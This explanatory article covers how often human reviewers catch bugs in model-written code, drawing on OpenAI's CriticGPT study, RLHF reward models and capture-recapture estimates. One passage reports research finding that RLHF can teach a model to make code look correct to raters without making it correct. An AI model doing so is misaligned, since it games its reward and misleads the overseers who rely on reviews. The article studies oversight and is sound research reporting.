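# How often human reviewers catch bugs in plausible model-written code

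## What a detection rate is and why training depends on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write computer code from a description in plain English. The code usually reads well, but some of it is wrong. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 poll by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, although more of them distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). A person reading the code is often the main safeguard against bugs. Researchers measure how well reviewers do this with a detection rate, which is the share of the bugs known to be present that a reviewer points out. The rate also matters to the companies that build the models, because they use people's verdicts on code to train the next model.

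A short function shows how a bug gets past a reader. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for Python code that opens the file at a given location but refuses any file outside a directory named "/safedir". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of how well people and models find errors in ChatGPT's code, print ChatGPT's answer to the same request. Cut down to its working parts, and with the variables renamed, it runs:

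```python
def get_file_object(path):
    allowed = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    requested = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not requested.startswith(allowed):
        raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
    return open(requested, "r")
```

The function turns both locations into absolute paths and raises an error unless the requested path starts with the allowed one. A reviewer who tries "/safedir/notes.txt" gets the file. "/etc/passwd" produces an error, and so does "/safedir/../etc/passwd", because `abspath` resolves the two dots, which mean "go up one level", before the comparison. But "/safedir2/salaries.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function opens it even though the request ruled out that directory.

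Another hole, which is harder to see, involves symbolic links. A symbolic link is a directory entry that redirects to another location. Because `abspath` does not follow links, a link inside "/safedir" can lead anywhere on the disk. Python's *os.path* module has a function for each problem. `realpath` resolves links, and `commonpath` compares whole directory names rather than comparing character by character, which is "not secure" according to the documentation. A sound check needs both functions. The model-written review that McAleese and colleagues print beside the code names both holes and recommends `commonpath`, which on its own closes only the "/safedir2" hole.

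People accept code like this. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 12% of the 33 participants with an AI assistant gave a secure answer to the "/safedir" question, compared with 29% of the 14 without one. Those percentages represent four people in each group, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, though the assisted participants did significantly worse on symbolic links. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security researcher's blog post, describes the same mistake in software released by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to give AI systems access to chosen folders. A user who allowed access to "/mnt/finance/data" also allowed access to "/mnt/finance/data-archived". The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), rates its severity 7.3, which counts as high.

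### From a rater's choice to a trained model

AI developers pay contractors to judge what their models write. These contractors (or raters, when they give scores) read a request and the answers to it, then record how good each answer is or which one is better. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the McAleese study, describes them as "AI trainers" who rate ChatGPT's responses against each other, and whose job gets harder as the model improves because the remaining mistakes are subtle. The contractors in the study reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run code and look things up while they wrote their reviews.

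The recorded judgements are preference data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that nobody can write down a formula for how good an answer is, so developers use people's choices instead. People judge too slowly to rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.

The usual method, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines, is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a number. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

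1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When two options have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the choices raters made have high probability.

Suppose a contractor compares the function above with a clumsier one that resolves links and compares whole directory names. The contractor misses the bug and picks the tidier version. The training data record a preference for the flawed function, but not that the contractor never thought of "/safedir2". Training then raises the flawed function's score relative to the sound one.

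In the last step, the model under training writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it rewards whatever raters approved, including code with bugs they missed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether a program is correct, whether a person rates it correct, and what score it earns in training. The training score comes from the human ratings and inherits their weaknesses, so a model that optimises it hard may get better at making programs look correct without making them correct more often.

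Bugs that most raters miss do more harm to training than random mistakes. If three raters in ten pick the worse answer at random, the reward model still scores the better one higher, but by a smaller margin. If nearly all raters overlook the same kind of bug and choose on tidiness instead, the flawed answer gets the higher score, and more data of the same sort will not correct it. This is why McAleese and colleagues worry about systematic flaws in human evaluation. Even when the average detection rate is respectable, almost everyone may miss one class of bug, and training can end up favouring code that contains it.

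Human approval is no longer the only training signal. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code, and that it sets those checks to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if that means flagging some correct code. A bug that one contractor misses therefore matters less. But someone has to evaluate the automated checks, and OpenAI again used human judges for the part of that work that involved a code reviewer's comments.

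### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer makes a false approval by passing a wrong program as correct, and raises a false alarm by reporting a problem that does not exist. Researchers also call a model's false alarm a hallucinated bug. A nitpick, a complaint that is true but trivial, falls between a real catch and a false alarm. One complaint in the model-written review of the "/safedir" function, that it opens files only for reading, is close to a nitpick because the request did not mention writing.

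Recall and precision are the standard measures of a reviewer's performance. Recall, another name for the detection rate, is the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. It is easy to do well on either alone, because a reviewer can get nearly perfect recall by complaining about every line, or nearly perfect precision by reporting only the one bug they are certain of.

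The detection rate and the false approval rate do not always add up to 100%. For example, a reviewer may reject the "/safedir" function because of an imagined fault in its error handling, which is neither a false approval nor a detection of the actual bug. Studies that collect verdicts can therefore give different figures from studies that collect written reviews, even with the same reviewers.

"False positive" has opposite meanings in two literatures. Wen and colleagues use it for a wrong program that a person judges correct, which is a false approval. In writing about code review tools, it means a wrong complaint. For example, a customer story on OpenAI's website credits CodeRabbit, an automated review service, with fewer false positives, meaning fewer false alarms. Both usages fit the statistical definition, but the "positive" result is "this program works" in the first and "there is a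 bug here" in the second.

To see how the errors combine, suppose a model writes 200 answers, of which 80 contain one bug each and 120 are sound. A lenient reviewer catches half of the bugs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound answers. A strict reviewer catches three quarters of the bugs and wrongly flags 20% of the sound answers. Every flagged answer is rejected.

| Invented figures | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
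|---|---|---|
| Buggy answers caught | 40 | 60 |
| Buggy answers that pass | 40 | 20 |
| Sound answers wrongly rejected | 12 | 24 |
| Sound answers that pass | 108 | 96 |
| All answers that pass | 148 | 116 |
| Share of passing answers with a bug | 27% | 17% |
| Precision | 77% | 71% |

Without review, 40% of the answers would be buggy. The lenient reviewer, who misses half the bugs, reduces that to 27% of accepted answers, and the strict reviewer reduces it to 17%. But the strict reviewer also rejects twice as many sound answers. This wastes work, and it also teaches the model to avoid sound code, because training treats each rejected answer as a bad example.

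Whether a strict reviewer is better than a lenient one depends on how common bugs are. In the table, the strict reviewer catches 20 more bugs than the lenient one but wrongly flags 12 more sound answers. If the model improves until only 20 of the 200 answers contain a bug, and the reviewers don't change, the strict reviewer catches 5 more bugs and wrongly flags 18 more sound answers. The lenient reviewer's precision also drops from 77% to 36%. A detection rate should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate, and a precision figure means little unless readers know how many of the programs were buggy.

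Trębacz and colleagues consider a comment on code worth making if the chance that it is right times the benefit of a correct comment exceeds the effort of checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. For a tool that working developers use, they gave up some recall for higher precision, reasoning that people bypass a noisy reviewer.

### Knowing what was there to find

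A reviewer who reports twelve real bugs may have found all the bugs in the code or only a third of them. The detection rate is the number of bugs found divided by the total number of bugs, so calculating it requires that total, or a good substitute for it, from a source other than the review itself. Studies of model-written code use three such sources.

To create an inserted bug, a person adds an error to a model's answer and records what it is and where. The researcher then knows the answer contains at least that bug. It is unclear how closely inserted bugs resemble the errors that models make, and McAleese and colleagues count the difference among the main limitations of their study.

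Test suites are well suited to detecting errors that the model made itself. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Wen and colleagues took their programming problems from APPS, a public collection with an average of 34 such tests per problem, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. This method determines whether the whole program passes but doesn't identify its individual bugs, and it is only as reliable as the tests. If the tests for the "/safedir" function include neither a neighbouring directory nor a link, the function will pass despite its flaws. Gao and colleagues report that others have found incorrect test cases and insufficient coverage in HumanEval, one of the most widely used collections of coding problems.

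Where there are no tests, a second reviewer can judge the same answer. This works for any kind of answer, including prose, but it is the weakest of the three methods because the second reviewer may miss what the first one missed or object to something that was fine. It measures disagreement between two fallible people. How reliably their disagreement reveals the first reviewer's mistakes depends on how much time, skill and help the second reviewer had.

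The wider literature on bugs in model-written code relies more on machines than on human readers. Of the 126 studies that Gao and colleagues reviewed, 39% found bugs by running the code, 35% by automated analysis of its text, and 28% by manual inspection, with some using more than one method.

Code is a good place to measure human oversight for the same reason. McAleese and colleagues chose it partly because buggy code does practical damage and partly because they expect future AI systems to do safety research that involves a lot of programming. They also chose it because evaluating code is "crisp", less subjective than evaluating open-ended conversation, though they add that this makes it only somewhat easier to tell whether a reported problem is real and important. The advantage is in telling whether the problem is real. Anyone who doubts the bug in the "/safedir" function can create a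 directory named "/safedir2", put a file in it and call the function. Whether the bug is important is harder to tell, because that depends on what else is on the disk.

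## Bugs inserted on purpose: how often paid contractors find them

McAleese and colleagues paid some contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code and others to review the altered code, to measure what reviewers miss. They took the questions and answers from OpenAI's RLHF data and kept only answers in which at least half the lines were Python. From each answer, they extracted the largest block of code and discarded the surrounding text.

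In the example they use to illustrate the procedure, a user has asked for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer is correct, and the contractor rewrites one expression in it:

```python
# ChatGPT's answer
def n_lists(n):
    return [ [] for _ in range(n) ]

# after the contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [ [] ] * n
```

If you call `n_lists(3)` and look at the output, you see three empty lists either way. But ChatGPT's version creates a new inner list on each pass through the loop, while the edited version creates a single inner list and repeats the reference to it n times. The difference shows only when somebody uses the result:

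```python
first, second, third = n_lists(3)
first.append("x")
print(second)
```

This prints an empty list with the original function and `['x']` with the edited one, because in the edited version `first` and `second` are the same list. A programmer who has made this mistake before will probably recognise it at once, but someone who hasn't could run the function, see three empty lists and miss the bug.

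After making the edit, the contractor writes an explanation of the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. In the example, the contractor explains that the code makes several references to one list, so editing any element changes them all. The contractor then asks a critic model to review the edited code. They submit the edit if the model misses the bug, and otherwise have to come up with a trickier one.

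The edited answers are short, averaging about 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the training data. Only one in twenty is longer than about 700 tokens. McAleese and colleagues report totals that imply roughly 7,300 edited answers in the training data, and they held back a separate subset for measurement.

Inserting bugs takes a lot of contractor time, and ChatGPT already makes plenty of mistakes on its own. The researchers' reasons for doing it anyway are mostly practical. Many of ChatGPT's answers contain no severe bug, so reviewing them yields little. When a critique makes an obscure claim about unmodified code, contractors may struggle to tell whether it is right, and they may not notice if the critique missed something important. A record of the inserted bug gives them something definite to check the critique against.

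### What the filter lets through

The contractors were supposed to confirm that the critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A language model can write a different critique each time it gets the same code, so a given bug has some probability p of being in any one critique. If the three attempts are independent, the model catches the bug every time with probability p³. The bug therefore passes the filter with probability

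1 − p³

A bug that the critic catches 99% of the time passes the filter with probability 0.03, one that it catches 90% of the time with probability 0.27, and one that it catches half the time with probability 0.875. The filter therefore removes bugs that the critic almost never misses and keeps most of the others, so a model can still do well on the bugs that remain.

Suppose that contractors invent equal numbers of plain bugs, which the critic catches 90% of the time, and subtle bugs, which it catches 50% of the time. Before filtering, the critic catches 70% of them on average. After filtering, about three quarters of the remaining bugs are subtle and the critic's average drops to 59%, which is a real but modest handicap for the model.

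The filter was weaker than the formula suggests, because McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule. They also replaced the critic model twice during data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT, the critic model that OpenAI was training. Still, the researchers report that the procedure made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the models and for the research team.

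### Who reviewed the code and what counts as a catch

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, and their five years of Python experience was self-reported. They took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer, a long time for such short code. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English, so they rarely declined to avoid code they did not understand.

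McAleese and colleagues used a measure called critique-bug inclusion to decide whether a reviewer had found the bug. A rater reads the critique and a description of the inserted bug, then rates whether the critique pointed out that bug. A score of 1 means "definitely missed", 4 means "I'm unsure" and 7 means "definitely included". The published chart converts these scores into a percentage of bugs caught, but the paper does not give the score at which a bug counts as caught.

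The raters saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. In the evaluation, nobody rated their own critique. This was a sensible precaution, because contractors who rated their own bug descriptions during training-data collection usually scored them higher than independent raters did. More experienced staff also rechecked a random sample of the ratings, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

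Critique-bug inclusion measures only whether a reviewer catches the inserted bug. ChatGPT's original answer may have contained another error before the contractor inserted one, and a reviewer who finds and perfectly explains that error but misses the inserted bug still gets a 1. The rating form has a separate comprehensiveness question, which asks whether the critique missed any clear and severe problem, but a rater must know all the severe problems to answer it.

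McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other more about critique-bug inclusion, meaning whether a critique included the inserted bug, than about comprehensiveness, nitpicks or hallucinated bugs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Agreement was probably higher for the inserted bug because matching a critique to a written description is mostly a reading task, which people can do without being able to find the bug themselves.

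Raters also agreed significantly more about which of two critiques was better when the code contained inserted bugs and they had a description of them. They often disagreed on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code with no reference bug. The researchers credit the description, which seems right, but the two sets also contained different code, so the comparison can't show how much of the higher agreement came from the description.

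### What the contractors missed, and why

The contractors caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique. CriticGPT had trained on code with inserted bugs and might have learned what contractors tend to insert, but ChatGPT had no such training and still did much better than the contractors.

McAleese and colleagues show the contractors' detection rate only as a bar on a scale from 0 to 100, with no value attached, and write only that the models caught "substantially more" bugs. A scatterplot in the appendix has an axis marked at 70% and 80%, which suggests the models' rates were somewhere in that region, though the paper does not report this as a result. The contractors' rate was well below that.

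The three percentages beside the neighbouring chart (64%, 76% and 85%) are predicted rates at which raters prefer one critique to another, not bug detection rates. They label a scale in Elo points, which are also used for chess ratings. Elo converts a lead into a predicted win rate as the Bradley–Terry model does, but in smaller units. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 300 gives 85%. The researchers report that raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. But those preferences also reflect accuracy, conciseness and general usefulness, so they don't measure the share of bugs caught.

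McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques to find out why the contractors did so badly. They attributed most of the gap to shorter reviews, missing domain knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order of importance. They give no counts, so the ranking is their judgement.

The reviewers spent 50 minutes on each answer, but contractors without a model's help made fewer comments, which gave them fewer chances to mention the inserted bug. If each comment had an independent 30% chance of identifying the bug, a review with four comments would catch it 76% of the time. (CriticGPT in its standard setting commented on four passages on average.) The 30% is invented and real comments aren't independent, but McAleese and colleagues did find that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the bug.

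However, the models' critiques also contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than the contractors' did. Part of the gap in detection rates may therefore come from how sure a reviewer has to be before reporting a bug. A contractor who suspects a bug but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it, while a model that lists every suspicion gets credit for the one that was right. Nobody in this study asked the contractors to list everything that might be wrong, so it is hard to know how much their detection rate would rise if they did.

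Lack of domain knowledge is harder to fix. Many tasks involved particular Python libraries, and the researchers could see that some contractors didn't know them. A reference manual helps a reviewer who already suspects that a function behaves strangely, but is less useful to one who has no reason to look the function up.

Models have the same weakness when the knowledge is obscure enough. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which models reviewed small sets of Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a mistake in the century rule for leap years, in every run. When bugs required specialist knowledge and the models had no specification to check against, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, but all five reviews criticized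 a sorting assumption instead and called the implementation correct. Five functions is a tiny sample and no people took part, but the results show how much a detection rate can depend on which bugs the experimenter picks.

McAleese and colleagues say that some of the inserted bugs are "just outright challenging to spot". This is partly because they told contractors to keep trying until the critic model made a mistake.

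They also say that it is "surely possible" to find people who would outperform the models. Their reviewers were a representative sample of the experienced contractors OpenAI used, not a group selected as the best available. That seriously restricts what the results can show about the limits of human code review. But these contractors are the right people to test if the concern is the quality of OpenAI's training data, because their judgements go into it.

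### How closely inserted bugs resemble real ones

An inserted bug could be unrealistically obvious. Contractors might leave traces when they edit, such as a change in style or a comment that no longer matches the code, and a reviewer could find the bug by looking for those traces.

McAleese and colleagues checked whether the edits had left a crude trace by training classifiers, models that only had to predict whether a piece of code had been tampered with. They trained classifiers of various sizes on pairs of good and bad code, and added good and bad code from other sources to make them as accurate as possible. The small classifiers did poorly on a test where guessing gives 50%, and accuracy improved smoothly with size. A small classifier should have been able to learn a crude trace, so this is decent evidence that the insertions were not trivially detectable.

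The larger classifiers may have detected the actual bugs, or they may have learned subtler signs of editing. The critic models, at least, do not seem to have depended on the same signs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

But the classifiers can't rule out that a well-hidden bug is a kind of mistake ChatGPT seldom makes. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than a set of ChatGPT's own bugs that contractors had already caught in ordinary work.

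Gao and colleagues found that studies of model-written code most often report functional and stability bugs, and that researchers attribute a substantial proportion of these to models making things up. A contractor trying to hide a subtle bug has little reason to add a call to a function that doesn't exist, because the program would fail as soon as someone ran that line. Inserted bugs therefore probably underrepresent the blatant errors that models make, which would lower the contractors' detection rate. They may also underrepresent misunderstandings of the request, where the code works but does the wrong job.

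*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about misunderstandings. The study followed 917 students in a programming course at the University of Auckland who wrote prompts for a model and received C code. If the code failed hidden tests, the student got it unchanged, with a natural bug. If it passed, the system asked the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for five versions with a realistic bug, and showed the student the first one that compiled and failed the tests. For example, a correct sorting function came back with its inner loop starting from the wrong position. The interface did not tell students whether their bug was natural or inserted.

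The students still treated the two kinds differently. They more often fixed inserted bugs by editing the code directly, and they were more likely to succeed on the next attempt. With natural bugs, they more often went back to the prompt to clarify a constraint, add an edge case or reword the task. This makes sense because each inserted bug was a local fault in an otherwise correct program, whereas many natural bugs came from a prompt that described the wrong task, so changing a line or two would not fix them.

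The experiment doesn't give a detection rate, because students saw which tests had failed and so knew that something was wrong. They were also beginners, and their own unclear prompts caused many of the natural bugs. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that people's performance on inserted bugs carries over to a model's own mistakes. It is also relevant to McAleese and colleagues' proposal to train models to insert bugs that look more like a model's usual errors. Pădurean and colleagues only prompted a model to insert bugs, rather than training it to, but the inserted bugs still differed in kind from the natural ones.

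### Whether the choice of bugs favours people or models

Contractors were supposed to keep a bug only if a model sometimes missed it. This filter would favour the human reviewers if the bugs that fool models were no harder than average for people, but it could make the contractors look worse if the same bugs fool people even more. The rows below extend the earlier example, with equal numbers of plain and subtle bugs, to show both possibilities. In each human row, people catch 40% of the bugs before filtering.

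| Invented detection rates | Plain bugs | Subtle bugs | Average before filter | Average after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic model | 90% | 50% | 70% | 59% |
| People who find both kinds equally hard | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| People whose rate drops as much as the model's | 60% | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| People who never find the subtle kind | 80% | 0% | 40% | 19% |

The model loses 11 points in this example. People lose nothing if they find both kinds of bug equally often, the same 11 points if their detection rate falls as steeply as the model's, and 21 points if they find no subtle bugs. So the filter narrows the gap between people and models unless the detection rate drops more from plain to subtle bugs for people than for the model.

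McAleese and colleagues say the filter made bugs harder for the research team to find as well, which is evidence against the row in which people's detection rate doesn't fall. The contractors therefore probably caught a smaller share of the inserted bugs than they would have without the filter. We don't know whether their rate fell more than the models' did, because the researchers don't report a comparison with unfiltered bugs. I would be surprised if the filter accounted for the whole gap, given how lenient it was.

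The gap between human and model reviewers was much smaller in a study without any such filter. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 problems into 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them, in sessions that averaged more than half an hour. The developers had a median of ten years' programming experience. Without a model's help, they found a median of 50% of the inserted problems. ChatGPT's reviews of the same programs identified 42% on average. ChatGPT missed, for example, an error in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

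The 50% can't replace the number that McAleese and colleagues leave out, because it measures something else. People had written the programs, and a professional developer had checked them before the researchers inserted any problems. Only about 14 of the 48 problems made a program behave wrongly. Most of the others were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code, overlong methods and documentation that did not match the program. Tufano and colleagues also avoided very obvious bugs, such as those that crash the program, but they did not test their choices against a model. They found no significant link between a developer's years of experience and the chance of finding a problem, although with 29 people they could easily have missed such a link.

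Human reviewers score much higher than models when the list of problems includes only those that people have already noticed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares 739 comments that human reviewers made on 240 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. The human reviewers automatically score 100% because the list was made from their comments. About 40% of ChatGPT's additional comments pointed to meaningful issues, but the list included none of these.

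Contractors in the same line of work as the reviewers inserted the bugs in the OpenAI study, and the filter put the models at a disadvantage, so one would expect the bugs to suit human reviewers fairly well. A contractor may still have used a library that most of the others didn't know, and subtle bugs might be especially hard for people to find. But these effects would have to be strong to explain why the contractors did so much worse than a version of ChatGPT with no special training in finding bugs.

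## Naturally occurring bugs: measuring without a known total

Researchers have a record of the bugs that contractors insert, but not of the mistakes a model makes on its own. They can pool everything that reviewers report, but the pool leaves out any bug that all the reviewers missed, which inflates each reviewer's detection rate. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 bugs, a group of reviewers finds 60 of them, and one member finds 45. That person's detection rate would be measured as 75%, because they found 45 of the 60 pooled bugs, when their true rate is 45%.

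Running the programs reveals some of the bugs. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) counts 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models in four programming languages. But it doesn't cover programs that run and give the wrong output, which are the ones that most need a human reader. Counting obvious failures as bugs can also inflate reviewers' catch rates, because a reviewer can find them just by running the program once. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), most of the programs that three models wrote would not run until somebody corrected them.

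The total also depends on what counts as an error. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of software written entirely by AI models, reports errors in roughly one of every four or five responses. For Claude's proposals about how to design or fix something, accuracy is 79% if proposals nobody adopted count as wrong, and 93% if they are excluded.

### Answers that a rater had already marked down

McAleese and colleagues used OpenAI's rating records to find real ChatGPT errors that somebody had already located. They picked programming tasks where the original rater had given ChatGPT's answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem, and they selected for well-written descriptions of the bug. They call this set Human Detected Bugs. Contractors wrote new critiques of the same code, and the people who rated these critiques could read the original rater's description, just as they could for an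 inserted bug.

These bugs are genuine, but a person has already found all of them, which can inflate the measured detection rate. Suppose ChatGPT's answers contain 50 plain bugs, which any rater has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 subtle ones, which any rater has a 20% chance of catching. A rater's true detection rate is then 50%. The original rater finds 40 plain bugs and 10 subtle ones, and these 50 form the set. A second rater catches 32 of the plain bugs and 2 of the subtle ones, or 68% of the set. The second rater scores above 50% only because the set contains four plain bugs for every subtle one.

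More generally, if p is the chance that a reviewer catches a particular bug, the expected detection rate on bugs that a similar reviewer has already found is

(average of p²) / (average of p)

In the example, this is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. The true rate is the average of p. The formula gives a higher figure whenever some bugs are harder to find than others.

Gao and colleagues describe a survey that suggests which bugs are underrepresented in the set. The 34 practitioners and researchers who responded found syntax errors and other low-level bugs easy to diagnose. They had more trouble with misinterpreted requests, unconfirmed assumptions, and missed edge cases. A rater who overlooks an edge case gives the answer a good score, so the bug never enters the set.

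McAleese and colleagues compared the detected bugs with the inserted ones. Raters judged the contractors' critiques comprehensive more often for code with detected bugs than for code with inserted ones, and they rated the inserted bugs as more severe. The difference in severity is a little surprising, because choosing answers with low scores should favour serious errors. Perhaps contractors who had to invent a bug made sure it was serious.

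The original raters missed hard bugs, which kept those bugs out of the detected set, while the contractors kept easy bugs out of the inserted set by trying to fool a critic model. The difference in comprehensiveness between the two sets therefore doesn't isolate the selection effect. An average ChatGPT bug could be harder to find than the detected bugs and easier than the inserted ones, but the comparison can't show that it is, or how close it would be to either set.

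The choice of bugs also appears to affect how people compare with models. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of the contractors 63% of the time on detected bugs, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs. One would expect a smaller gap on detected bugs, because people are known to be able to find them. But CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, so it may have been better at criticising code that contained them.

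### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Software engineers needed to estimate the total number of bugs in a program long before language models could write code, and they borrowed a method from wildlife biology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

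Two people who review the same code separately can replace the two catches. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 bugs, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 bugs appear on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 bugs, or half of them. If B also found half of all the bugs in the code, then B's 15 bugs are half of the total, which must be 30. In general,

estimated total = (bugs found by A × bugs found by B) / bugs found by both

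The reviewers found 25 different bugs between them, so the estimate implies that 5 more escaped both.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reach the same total another way. Ten bugs are on A's list only, 5 are on B's list only, and 10 are on both. If the two reviewers' successes are independent, the number that neither found is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5. The paper also recommends Chapman's version of the formula for the total, which corrects a bias in small samples. It adds one to A's total, B's total and the number on both lists, then subtracts one from the result, which gives 29.5 bugs here. Chapman's version also works when the lists don't overlap, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

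*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the method's use in software to Harlan Mills of IBM. In 1972, Mills proposed planting errors in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real errors remained. A year later, another researcher, Basin, replaced the planted errors with the errors found by a second tester. One objection to Mills's approach was that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. It applies less to the OpenAI study, because contractors deliberately made the inserted bugs hard to find.

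The calculation only works if someone confirms that each reported bug is real and identifies duplicate reports. If A and B each add 5 different false alarms to their lists, the estimate becomes 25 × 20 / 10 = 50 instead of 30. This would be a serious problem if one reviewer were a language model, because the models in the OpenAI study hallucinated far more bugs than the contractors. Reviewers with different specialties can also raise the estimate. If A knows security and B knows numerical methods, their lists may hardly overlap even though they have found most of the bugs between them.

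### When both reviewers miss the same bugs

The estimate is too low if B tends to miss the bugs that A misses. Even if the reviewers work separately, this happens when some bugs are harder to find than others, as in the example with 50 plain bugs and 50 subtle ones.

| Invented figures | 20 and 15 bugs found | 50 plain and 50 subtle bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 20 | 50 |
| Found by B | 15 | 50 |
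| Found by both | 10 | 34 |
| Different bugs found | 25 | 66 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 74 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 5 | 8 |
| Actual number missed by both | unknown | 34 |

In the last column, the reviewers have missed 34 bugs, but the formula gives an estimate of only 8. Each reviewer found 34 of the 50 bugs the other found, so each appears to have a detection rate of 68% when the true rate is 50%. The same error affects the Human Detected Bugs set, because in both cases one person is tested on the bugs another person found.

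Some bugs may also be impossible for any reviewer to find. If the code contained 30 more bugs that neither reviewer could find, only the last number in the table would change. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a method that allows for correlation between inspectors. This could help when reviewers partly share a weakness, but if no reviewer ever reports a certain class of bug, the method has no data on that class to work with.

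Reviewers seem likely to miss the same bugs when code is fluent. Two contractors who have never used a library will probably both overlook a misuse of it. People may also investigate properly only after something makes them suspicious. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts checking data analyses done by AI. They first asked what the tool had done, then turned to whether the results made sense once something looked off. If a wrong program has sensible names and tidy comments, two reviewers could both stop after the first kind of check.

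Briand and colleagues tested the method on experiments in which software professionals at NASA had inspected requirements documents with known defects, applying several versions of the estimate to every possible combination of inspectors. The median estimates were consistently too low, especially with few inspectors. With three inspectors, the best version was typically off by more than 27%. With four or more, versions that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues advise against using the method with fewer than four inspectors.

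El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favourable to using two inspectors, but they judge the estimate by a less demanding standard. They simulated two-person code inspections under 48 sets of conditions, mainly to see whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting the code again. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. If inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, they appear to have found 83% when they really found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, the average for inspections in a literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, so a team aiming for that average would correctly decide not to inspect the code again.

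The reviewers in the last column of the table, however, would stop too early if they aimed to find 70% of the bugs, which El-Emam and Laitenberger treat as best in class. They found 66%, but the estimate implies they found about 90%. Once someone has removed the false alarms, a two-reviewer estimate is safer to read as a rough minimum for the total number of bugs, at least when the reviewers have similar training.

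### Users' verdicts checked against experts and tests

Researchers can avoid relying on the reviewers' own finds by establishing beforehand which answers are wrong, using more time or better tools than the reviewers get. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* for the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. Two of the researchers then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answers and with documentation, which took about 216 hours of work. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, although this includes false explanations and misunderstood questions as well as faulty code. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong uses of a library or function, and only 2% were syntax errors.

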